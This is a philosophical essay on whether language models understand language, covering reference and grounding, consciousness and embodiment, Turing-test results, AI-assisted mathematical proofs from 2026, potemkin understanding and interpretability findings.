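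In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no history, but he goes home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on writing Davidson's articles. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean anything by his words, because he never learned them.

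The computer equivalent would be a power surge that happened to write the weights of a working language model onto a blank drive. The model's word "Napoleon" would have no more connection to Napoleon than the ants' trail has to Peano. But if someone gave the model, or Swampman, the puzzle about the barge, and it worked out the answer and explained why, Davidson would have to deny that this showed any understanding. That seems too strict to me, at least about the relations between weight, volume and displaced water. It is stricter still for mathematics, because nobody has had causal contact with a prime number, so it isn't clear what history someone would need to understand Euclid's proof.

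In practice, nothing comes into being the way Swampman does. A system that answers hard questions well must have acquired that ability somehow, so its history is useful evidence about whether it understands, even if that history isn't part of what understanding is.

Machine-written text is a more realistic test. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on it can improve a model's performance while weakening its link to the world. But at least one part of that link, reference, doesn't weaken as the chain of speakers gets longer. We still refer to Julius Caesar through some two thousand years of other speakers, and a photocopy of a photocopy of an essay on Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. So a model trained only on another model's explanations of ice could still use "ice" to refer to ice.

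Accuracy is more easily lost. Each generation of models can add its own errors, and Chen and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which repeated training on machine output ruins a model's performance. Reference can also fail at the source. If one model invents a Victorian chemist and a second learns about him from its output, the second model's chain of reference leads back to no real person, however much text about him it was trained on.

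### Referring without understanding

These cases suggest that reference is too easy to achieve to amount to understanding. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms while understanding very little about them. Luke refers to Peano even though the only thing he thinks he knows about him is false. The program that copies single words at random understands nothing, but if Lederman and Mahowald are right, its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language, and they say that grounded states are probably not enough for understanding.

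Reference may still be necessary for understanding some subjects. A system whose states had nothing to do with ice might grasp how density, volume and floating are related, but it would be odd to say it understood *ice*. So if a model can inherit reference, critics can no longer object that its words are about nothing, though they can still object that it understands no more about ice than Luke does about Peano. To answer them, we would have to test whether the model can explain and predict what ice does, or find out how it produces its answers.

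### Images, sensors and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so training a model on images or giving it a robot's cameras and arms would not by itself solve the grounding problem. They imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Developers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds from what came before. The network would link the word "ice" to the sight of frost and the feeling of cold fingers. But it would have learned this from records of other people's contact with ice, as a language model does. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see this as a difference of degree.

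Floridi and colleagues go further and count a photograph as more human content, because it is a representation that people made with a device. They argue much the same about robots, which process sensor data but, they say, lack the experience of the world that human perception provides. This resembles Searle's answer to the robot reply, that the camera only sends the man in the room more symbols. But human eyes also send the brain only signals. If a robot's signals can't connect it to ice and ours can, the difference has to lie in the experience itself, so the objection is no longer about where the data comes from.

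Sensors matter because they let a system check what it has inherited. Suppose a model controls a cold store, and the manual gives the room's temperature as −18°C. If the thermometer reads +3°C, the model can conclude that the manual is wrong about the room and that the ice in it will melt. A model with only the manual could not find this out. Both models use the word "ice" for ice, but only the first has a connection to this particular ice that doesn't depend on anyone's description of it.

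Tools give a model even closer contact with things that exist inside computers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, a model that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the words "file" and "delete". Here it isn't relying on people who have handled files on its behalf. But the feedback mostly arrives as text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use it in later training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, no known study has tested whether acting this way changes how a model represents what its words stand for.

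## Whether understanding needs experience, a body or intentions

A model may learn the word "ice" from what people wrote about it, and may even read a thermometer in a cold store, but presumably it has never felt cold, kept its balance on a frozen step or wanted to warn anyone about one. Some philosophers and scientists think understanding requires conscious experience, a body or intentions, though they disagree about which. These requirements are separate, since a paralysed person still has experiences and intentions, and a robot that walks across ice may feel nothing.

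### The feeling of understanding

"The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken is cooked or that it is hungry. Most people notice a difference when their reading switches from one meaning to the other, even though the sounds are the same. Someone who knows no English hears the same sounds but understands neither meaning.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says that understanding is partly something we do, which ChatGPT does astonishingly well, and partly this feeling, which ChatGPT lacks. His blog post *Understanding Understanding* (2021) defines understanding as a correct causal explanation, grounded in observation and measurement, plus what it feels like to understand. By this definition, he says, physicists don't understand quantum mechanics, even though they can predict the results of experiments.

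The philosopher Terry Horgan goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states whose felt character is itself directed at something. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common picture that what a state feels like has nothing to do with what it is about. On that picture, an itch has a feel but isn't about anything, and a belief is about something but has no feel. If Horgan is right, a machine that feels nothing has no thoughts about ice, however good its answers are.

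The feeling of understanding is often wrong. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Harnad accepts that the feeling can be mistaken, but this doesn't undermine his definition, which also requires a correct explanation. These mistakes show that the feeling isn't enough for understanding, but they don't show that we can understand without it.

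Unconscious understanding would be a better counterexample. Havlík quotes Søgaard's "empirical observation that language understanding can be unconscious". For example, if the word "doctor" flashes on a screen too briefly for people to report seeing it, they may still recognise "nurse" slightly faster afterwards. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* points out that complex and even emotionally responsive behaviour can happen without awareness. But recognising a word slightly faster is a very small part of understanding, and it happens in people who are otherwise conscious.

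A simpler example is a physicist who is fast asleep and still understands why ice floats, although she isn't feeling anything about it. Harnad could reply that she would have the feeling if she woke up and thought about ice. That seems fair, but it changes the requirement from having the feeling to being able to have it.

Harnad also admits that he can't say what the feeling does. He calls this its "apparent causal superfluousness", meaning that a full account of what people can do doesn't seem to need it. If so, an explanation of ice without the feeling would seem to lack only the feeling itself.

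Pepperell (2022), in *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?*, suggests that experience plays a part in understanding. One of his examples is a puzzle that asks for a word linking three others, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People search, perhaps with some frustration, and feel a small burst of pleasure when they think of "cheese". Pepperell hypothesizes that the prospect of this pleasure keeps people searching, and that consciousness lets them hold many different ideas together without blurring them. He thinks the lack of both might partly explain why AI systems did badly on difficult or unfamiliar cases.

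Pepperell's evidence is suggestive at best. In one experiment, researchers applied a magnetic pulse to people's brains and could tell how conscious they were from how varied and integrated the resulting activity was. This shows that consciousness accompanies integration in human brains, but not that integration requires consciousness. In another study he cites, on word puzzles like the one above, a possible reward could motivate people even when the cue was too faint for them to notice, which suggests that rewards can affect people unconsciously. Pepperell was also comparing people with systems such as BERT, an early language model. Later models handle unfamiliar problems far better, although nobody set out to give them experiences. If these later models feel nothing, then a lack of feeling doesn't explain why the earlier ones did worse.

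### A chatbot that passes every test

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) ask whether an imaginary chatbot called Z understands. Z excels on every existing language test and will excel on any that anyone invents. Anyone can inspect its code, weights and training data. It seems to have no experiences.

People who say machines can understand are using what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which a model has of a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. People who say machines can't are using conscious understanding, which also requires the model to be conscious. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quoted in 1950, wanted a machine to write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", while a benchmark designer only wants the sonnet to be good. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't take sides, but they argue that AI researchers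 have been using both definitions without noticing.

Much of the dispute is about what the word "understands" means. Two people could agree on everything Z can do, how it does it and that it feels nothing, yet still disagree about whether it "understands".

Some of the disagreement would remain, though. If Pepperell is right that experience improves performance, it may be impossible to build Z without making it conscious. Horgan would say that Z's states aren't about ice, which is a claim about Z rather than about the word "understand". Anyone with a model-based account would want to know how Z produces its answers. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z can't be looking up memorised answers, because its memory is finite and language isn't, but ruling out memorisation leaves many other possible mechanisms.

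Their definition of conscious understanding also seems too easy to satisfy. It requires a model to perform well and to be conscious, but doesn't require the two to be related. By this definition, Z would consciously understand tax law if it felt a faint warmth whenever its chips were running. People who think experience matters presumably mean the experience of grasping tax law. *Haugeland's understanding* criticises "additive" theories of understanding in general, and this definition looks like a clear case of one, since it simply adds consciousness to performance.

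### The copyist and the group

In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that a system like Z would really understand. They distinguish structural meaning, or how concepts are connected, from phenomenal access, the experience of grasping those connections. One of their examples is the mathematical concept of a group. (The rotations of a square form a group, because any two of them combine to make another and each can be undone.) When mathematicians such as Évariste Galois introduced the concept, it already had consequences that nobody had thought of, so there was more to its meaning than anyone had experienced. They argue that a language model that responds to such connections, and makes sensible new ones, understands them without experiencing them. They compare this to dancing, which a person can do well while barely aware of the individual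 movements.

The example of the group isn't enough to prove their point, because the unknown consequences also followed from the definition printed in a closed book, which understood nothing. Their argument depends on the further claim that responding to the connections is enough for understanding, which their opponents deny. They also argue that word frequencies in texts by people and by language models follow Bose–Einstein statistics, a formula that physicists use for certain quantum particles. But they concede that a program pasting together old texts would produce the same frequencies, and that their case doesn't depend on this evidence.

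The hieroglyph copyist Krzanowski imagines is the opposite case, since he has experience without understanding. He is fully conscious and draws every sign on purpose, but Krzanowski thinks he lacks a commitment to the truth of what the signs represent. If an inscription falsely says that a king won a battle, a copyist who reproduces it faithfully hasn't made a mistake about the battle, because he had no view about it.

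Krzanowski's copyist, who is conscious but can't read the hieroglyphs he copies, shows that consciousness isn't sufficient for understanding, which is all Krzanowski claims. Horgan could reply that the copyist has the wrong experience, since he sees shapes where a reader would think of a king. But we can say what the copyist lacks without mentioning experience. He can't translate the inscription, notice a scribe's mistake or suggest what was on the missing part of the stone. If he learned to do all this, we would say he had learned to read hieroglyphs, and we wouldn't first ask how it felt. So the example is at least as useful to people who think understanding is an ability as it is to Krzanowski.

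### Bodies and know-how

Masi (2024), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, doubts that giving a machine a body would be enough to give it understanding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began his attack on artificial intelligence in the 1960s, thought that a body was at least a large part of what computers lacked. He criticised the same restaurant programs as Searle did. They could say whether the customer ate the hamburger, but not whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. His argument was roughly this:

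1. Understanding everyday situations depends on a background of know-how about moving, handling things and dealing with people.
2. Nobody can turn this background into a list of facts and rules, because it takes more know-how to recognise when each rule applies.
3. People have this know-how because they have bodies and needs, which make some things matter to them and others not.
4. So a computer that has only facts and rules doesn't understand everyday situations.

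Dreyfus called the skilled use of this know-how "coping". A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor told her to. An experienced driver hears the engine straining and changes gear without thinking, and may be unable to state any rule she followed.

Dreyfus was right that programmers would struggle to write down common sense. But language models don't work from a list that someone wrote, and current models have no trouble with the questions about the waitress. Dreyfus thought neural networks were more promising than rules, but he also thought they would require bodies and needs like ours to generalise as we do. This now looks wrong for conversations about restaurants. Chalmers (2024) reports in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that versions of GPT-4 with and without image processing got very similar scores on exams. He adds that researchers have found it surprisingly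 easy to adapt what a text-only model has learned to the task of controlling a body.

A body matters more when the subject is a bodily skill. A model without a body might explain how a cyclist balances, but it can't ride a bicycle, and knowing how to ride is part of what people mean by understanding bicycles.

Other critics, such as Cheryl Chen in the Harvard Gazette, say that a machine must be embedded in the world to understand. Chalmers formulates one version of this criticism as the argument that language models have no genuine thoughts, because genuine thought requires senses and they have none.

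Chalmers rejects the claim that thought requires senses. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that he couldn't feel them. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure he existed. Chalmers imagines a more extreme "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, or even mental images. It could still judge that one plus one is two, prove that infinitely many primes exist and wonder what was causing its thoughts. Chalmers argues that research on human concepts suggests some thoughts depend on the senses or the body, but doesn't suggest that all of them do. A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "painful" or "dancing". If it could also read and write, other people's words would let it think about water or Barack Obama.

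His argument shows at most that such a thinker is possible in principle. He accepts that a human born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. He also assumes that pure thinkers would be conscious. So even if he is right that thinking doesn't require a body, it might still require experience.

People born blind provide some evidence about whether understanding needs experience. John Locke told of a blind man who studied colours for a long time and then announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. In 2021, the psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they explained this in similar ways. They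 also made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. The blind participants understood how an object's colour depends on what kind of thing it is, even though they had missed some of the facts.

These results show that people can learn a lot about colour from conversation alone. But the results don't show that a mind could do without a body or senses altogether, because blind people have bodies and other senses. Søgaard suggests that a language model could have colour concepts because of how its internal states are organised, without having seen anything.

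Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary is about what such knowledge leaves out. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. Then she leaves and sees something red. Chalmers thinks her concept of red was incomplete until then. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi think she only gains a new kind of access to something she already understood. Chalmers seems right if the subject is what red looks like, because Mary didn't know that in her room. But she did already understand why stop signs are red.

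Number theory is a much harder case for the view that understanding needs a body, because the proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't depend on having one. Children often learn to count on their fingers, which may help to explain how people come to understand numbers, and some psychologists argue that even people's concepts of numbers have a sensory basis. But Chalmers points out that Lawrence Barsalou, one of the best-known defenders of that view, allows that an AI system might have concepts without a sensory basis.

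### Having something to say

Suppose a woman wants a skater to believe that the ice on a pond is thin. She could drop a stone on it and let him see it crack, or she could shout "Thin ice!" In his 1957 article *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that a speaker means something only in cases like the shout. When she shouts, the woman intends the skater to believe that the ice is thin, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. The crack would convince him even if he thought the stone had fallen by accident.

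Critics of language models say that nothing in them corresponds to the woman's intention. In a 2021 passage that Goldstein and Stanovsky quote, Emily Bender and her co-authors wrote that people who use language have "communicative intents" and keep track of one another's mental states. Landgrebe and Smith contrast language as people use it with the inert strings of symbols on a hard drive. If a speaker needs Grice's intentions to mean anything, and models have no intentions, then a model never means anything by what it writes.

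Grice's conditions are demanding even for people. A toddler who says "milk" wants milk, but she probably doesn't intend her father to recognise her intention. Søgaard asks what "extra baggage" of this kind adds to an account of understanding. A follower of Grice could reply that the toddler's word gets its meaning from what older speakers intend by it, but then a model's words might get their meanings the same way. It is also disputed whether models lack intentions, since an interpretivist would credit them with whatever intentions best explain what they do.

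Even if models never mean anything by what they say, they might still understand what other people say, because a person can do one without the other. A tourist who reads a sentence aloud from a Hungarian phrasebook to ask for the station means something by it, although she can't tell which word is "station" and won't be able to follow the answer. A man listening to a radio talk may understand all of it without trying to tell anyone anything.

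Intentions matter for comprehension mostly because listeners have to work out what speakers intend. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a colleague who is praised only for always being on time. Most readers will infer that the writer could think of nothing better to say. Language models get many inferences like this right. Perhaps nobody can recognise intentions without having had some, but that needs an argument, because people can recognise many states they have never been in, such as a craving for nicotine.

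### Arithmetic, ice and grief

None of the three requirements is very plausible for arithmetic. Harnad's definition of understanding doesn't fit arithmetic well, because nothing causes there to be infinitely many primes, and nobody discovered this by measuring. Mathematicians may enjoy the moment when a proof becomes clear, but they get the same feeling from proofs that turn out to be wrong. If a student can give Euclid's proof and explain why he added 1 instead of 2, her teacher has no reason to ask about her body or her feelings. We would have a reason to require experience of a machine only if Horgan were right that a state can't be about anything without experience.

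Understanding ice only partly depends on having a body. Ice floats because it is less dense than water, and having felt ice doesn't help to explain this. But someone who has fished on a frozen lake for forty winters may be able to tell from the sound of the ice whether it will hold. That kind of understanding takes practice with real ice, which requires a body of some sort. It is less clear that it requires felt experience, since a robot with good microphones might learn to do the same.

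Much of what people understand about grief doesn't seem to depend on having grieved, although grief is the subject for which experience is most plausibly necessary. A counsellor who has never lost anyone can learn that grief often returns on anniversaries, that people can be angry with someone for dying, and that a widow may get through the funeral calmly and then break down weeks later when she finds her husband's shoes. The counsellor may then understand a client better than a friend who assumes that everyone grieves as he did. A language model might be able to learn these things too.

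But people who say that nobody understands what they are going through often mean that nobody knows what it is like. The counsellor can partly grasp this by remembering being homesick or going through a breakup. A machine that had never felt anything would have no feelings of its own to draw on. This kind of understanding requires experience almost by definition, because its object is an experience.

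Intentions aren't needed to understand grief, but they matter for consoling someone. A model could write a widow a letter that showed an accurate grasp of her situation, and it might comfort her. If she then learned that nobody had meant it, she could reasonably feel that she had not received condolences, even though the letter was accurate.

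## What performance shows

A teacher can judge whether a pupil understands why ice floats only by what the pupil says and does. In 1950, Turing proposed judging machines in much the same way.

### Turing's game

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

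Turing accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would play the imitation game badly, so losing would not show that it can't think. But if a machine played well, he saw no reason to deny it the "polite convention" by which we assume that other people think. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning.

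Turing also noticed that examiners already play this game, without the second contestant, when they use an oral exam to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine on a sonnet it had written that compared someone to a summer's day. When the examiner asks why it didn't choose a winter's day, which would also scan, the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one.

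In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) followed Turing's design fairly closely, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants serving both as judges and as the machines' human rivals.

| Machine | Undergraduates who picked it as the human | Online participants who picked it as the human |
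| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did no better than chance at telling it from a person. Both models met this standard with the persona, but neither did so reliably without it. Turing's forecast was less demanding, and GPT-4.5 met it even without a persona, when judges were right in only 64% of all its games.

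A later trial took place in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. These results show no sign that the judges could spot the machine, though 36 games may be too few to reveal a modest ability to do so.

The successful persona was a quiet 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and usually replied in fewer than five words. The model was instructed not to pretend to know much about the world. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. Turing had anticipated this in a sample dialogue in his paper, where a player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and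 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

So a machine can lose this game because it shows too much understanding, and it can win while saying very little. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain a win, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a good argument that GPT-4.5 closely resembles people, but not that it understands any particular subject. They conclude that the test measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence directly. Turing's oral exam is a better test of understanding, because showing knowledge doesn't count against the machine.

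### Answers that nobody could look up

A correct answer tells an examiner most when the candidate could not have read it anywhere. Two mathematical results from 2026 meet this condition.

The first concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different points that are close enough together can't land in the same place. According to the Jacobian conjecture, this is then true of any two points, however far apart they are.

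In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao writes it out on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It is a map of three numbers, x, y and z, whose determinant is always −2. Three different points land on (−1/4, 0, 0). The formula for the last of the three outputs is

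2x − 3x²y − x³z

which is plainly 0 at the first point, (0, 0, −1/4). At the second, (1, −3/2, 13/2), it comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0.

The map is easy to check but was hard to find. For a map of this complexity, the determinant could have had 1,299 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to be zero. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map.

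The model could not have recalled the answer either. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and the problem was still open, which was consistent with any text written before the discovery.

People chose the problem and announced the result. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a separate proof-checking program. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

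People also worked out afterwards why the map works. In Tao's account, it is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually has three different roots. Any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same product. But a small change in the input moves the roots only slightly, so neighbouring inputs can't give the same product in this way. Someone who knew only the formula could verify that the conjecture was false without understanding any of this. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that the AI gave no explanation. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have explained the map.

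The second result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independent checkers.

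The human share was larger this time. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion towards the end, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide. The proof is therefore better evidence about the pair as a distributed system than about Claude alone.

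It isn't clear how well anyone understood the proof when it came out. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Experts told Quanta Magazine that his short note on the main ideas made no sense to them. The checkers establish that each step follows from earlier ones, which they can do without grasping what the proof is about.

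Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. The new proof is more than 200 times shorter, which suggests progress if understanding is a kind of compression, though the first version may just have been very repetitive. We would learn more by asking Claude which assumptions a certain step needs, or where the argument would fail for a slightly different function. The mathematician David Holmes told Quanta Magazine that we traditionally expect an author to be able to answer further questions.

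These results show that language models do more than retrieve answers people have already written. On an ability-based account, they are also very good evidence that Claude understands a lot of mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that it understands other subjects. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

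### Failures on easy questions

We normally assume that someone who can solve very hard problems in a subject can also solve the easy ones. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams depend on assumptions of this kind. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each produces a recognisable pattern of mistakes. A pupil who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write faulty haiku. A teacher can therefore learn a lot from one question about the definition.

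Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels each relevant piece of text 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation in F_h that gives all the correct answers. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, so it could match f* on every keystone question and still differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

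The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers also asked it to use the concept.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
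| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

(The first rate looks worse than it is, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1.)

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to follow the scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. In another, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked its own answer wrong. Such cases suggest that the models lacked a consistent idea of the concepts, rather than having a consistent but mistaken one.

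These results come from older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so we can't infer from the failure rates how often current models fail. The study had no human control group. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, which is plausible for rhymes but less so for game theory, where many students can recite a definition but get stuck on an exercise. The researchers also simulated a stricter test, in which models had to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed it gave only modestly more reliable answers afterward.

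A model can get a few easy questions wrong without having misunderstood anything. Suppose a model got 97% of such questions right on a single try, but only 86% when it had to answer each one correctly five times in a row. A 3% chance of a random slip on every try would be enough to produce that drop. People slip too, and we still think someone who occasionally writes 7 × 8 = 54 understands multiplication. It would be more worrying if the model kept failing the same questions, or if it regularly changed its reply when a question was reworded in a way that didn't affect the correct answer.

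Some failures also have more to do with sight than with understanding. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, revealed consistent weaknesses in recent models. A model that miscounts the ice cubes in a photograph has failed at seeing, but it may still understand why they float. Such failures matter a great deal for a robot that pours drinks, but they are weak evidence that a model discussing density doesn't understand it.

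### From answers to a whole mind

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that what language models do is enough to show that they have minds. They call this the "Whole Hog Thesis". As *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them, ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Their argument is roughly this:

1. ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and helps people with tasks, and these descriptions are literally true.
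2. Such activities are connected to mental states. Answering a question is a sign of knowledge, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts has intentions and desires.
3. So we have good reason to think that ChatGPT understands, knows, believes, wants and intends things.

Cappelen and Dever treat performance as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one. Block's machine, which only looks up recorded replies, is therefore not a direct counterexample to their view. They are also not much troubled by hallucinations and mistakes in reasoning, because people also say false things and reason badly, and we still credit them with minds.

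A critic could dispute the first step by saying that ChatGPT "answers" only in the sense that a cash machine does. The second step is more vulnerable, because it relies on connections we learned from people, in whom the abilities usually come together. Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models of 2025 often failed to use concepts they could define. Pointing out that people make mistakes too doesn't defend the step, because people rarely explain a rhyme scheme perfectly and then fail to find a rhyme for "cat". It is also harder for Cappelen and Dever to take the connections for granted, because they want philosophy of language and mind to stop assuming that speakers are human.

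They could reply that we can test the connections one at a time, which seems the best way to use their argument. If a model that explains floating can also predict, diagnose and correct mistakes about it, we have good reason to say it understands floating, but we would need separate evidence that it wants anything.

### Questions about floating ice

Suppose a model has explained that ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than water. An examiner could test whether the model grasps density or has only memorised the explanation by asking questions that the explanation doesn't answer. In these examples, water has a density of 1.0, ice 0.92 and paraffin 0.8.

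| Question | Correct answer | Why the memorised explanation is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a large block of ice have a bigger share of its volume under water than a small one? | No, the share is 92% for both | It doesn't mention size |
| Would ice float higher in a pool inside a base on the Moon? | No, because the ice and the water both lose the same proportion of their weight | It doesn't mention gravity |
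| Does ice made from heavy water, whose density is about 1.02, float in ordinary water? | No, it sinks | Heavy water also expands as it freezes, so the explanation suggests that its ice floats |
| Someone gently pours paraffin over floating ice until it is covered. Does the ice move up or down relative to the water? | Up | It mentions only one liquid |
| How could you make the ice in a glass of water sink without touching the ice? | Add alcohol until the liquid is less dense than the ice | It treats floating as a fact about ice alone |

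Many people would guess that the paraffin pushes the ice down. But floating ice displaces its own weight of liquid, and some of that liquid is now paraffin. If f is the share of the ice that is in the water,

1.0 × f + 0.8 × (1 − f) = 0.92

so f is 0.6. Before anyone poured the paraffin, it was 0.92.

A pupil who got the last three questions right would convince most teachers, but a model might have read a version of the paraffin puzzle, so the examiner should change the numbers. With a lower liquid of density 1.1 and an upper one of 0.9, only a tenth of the ice is in the lower liquid, and probably no one has written that down. The examiner should also ask each question several times in different words, in separate conversations, and have the model mark its own answers.

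The pattern of mistakes matters more than the total score. A model that predicts the ice rises but calculates 0.7 probably made an arithmetic error. If it fails only when the question comes as a drawing, the problem is more likely its vision. But if it predicts that the ice rises when someone adds the paraffin and rises again when they skim it off, it isn't working from a consistent idea of floating, even if its original explanation was perfect.

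## What has been found inside language models

A model that keeps answering the paraffin question correctly when the numbers in it change probably has some general method for working out how things float. Its answers don't show what that method is, but researchers can look for it directly because they can read and change every value inside a network while it runs. They want to know whether the first stage of training, which rewards a network only for predicting text, also gives it an internal structure that matches what the text is about.

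### Features, connections and circuits

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space, as (8, 3) were the rattlesnake's coordinates on the graph of how lethal and how fast animals are. Moving a point along the first axis of that graph makes the animal deadlier. A direction that stands for a property in this way is called a feature.

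Queloz and Beckmann describe a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to paraphrases and to pictures of it. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. Training also creates connections between features, so that activity in one raises or lowers activity in another. A connection from Michael Jordan to basketball lets a model name the sport he played. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a procedure, such as adding two numbers.

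Features are hard to find because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network, with 30 million units, to imitate parts of the model. Few of these units are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers then drew graphs of how the active units affected one another on the way to an answer.

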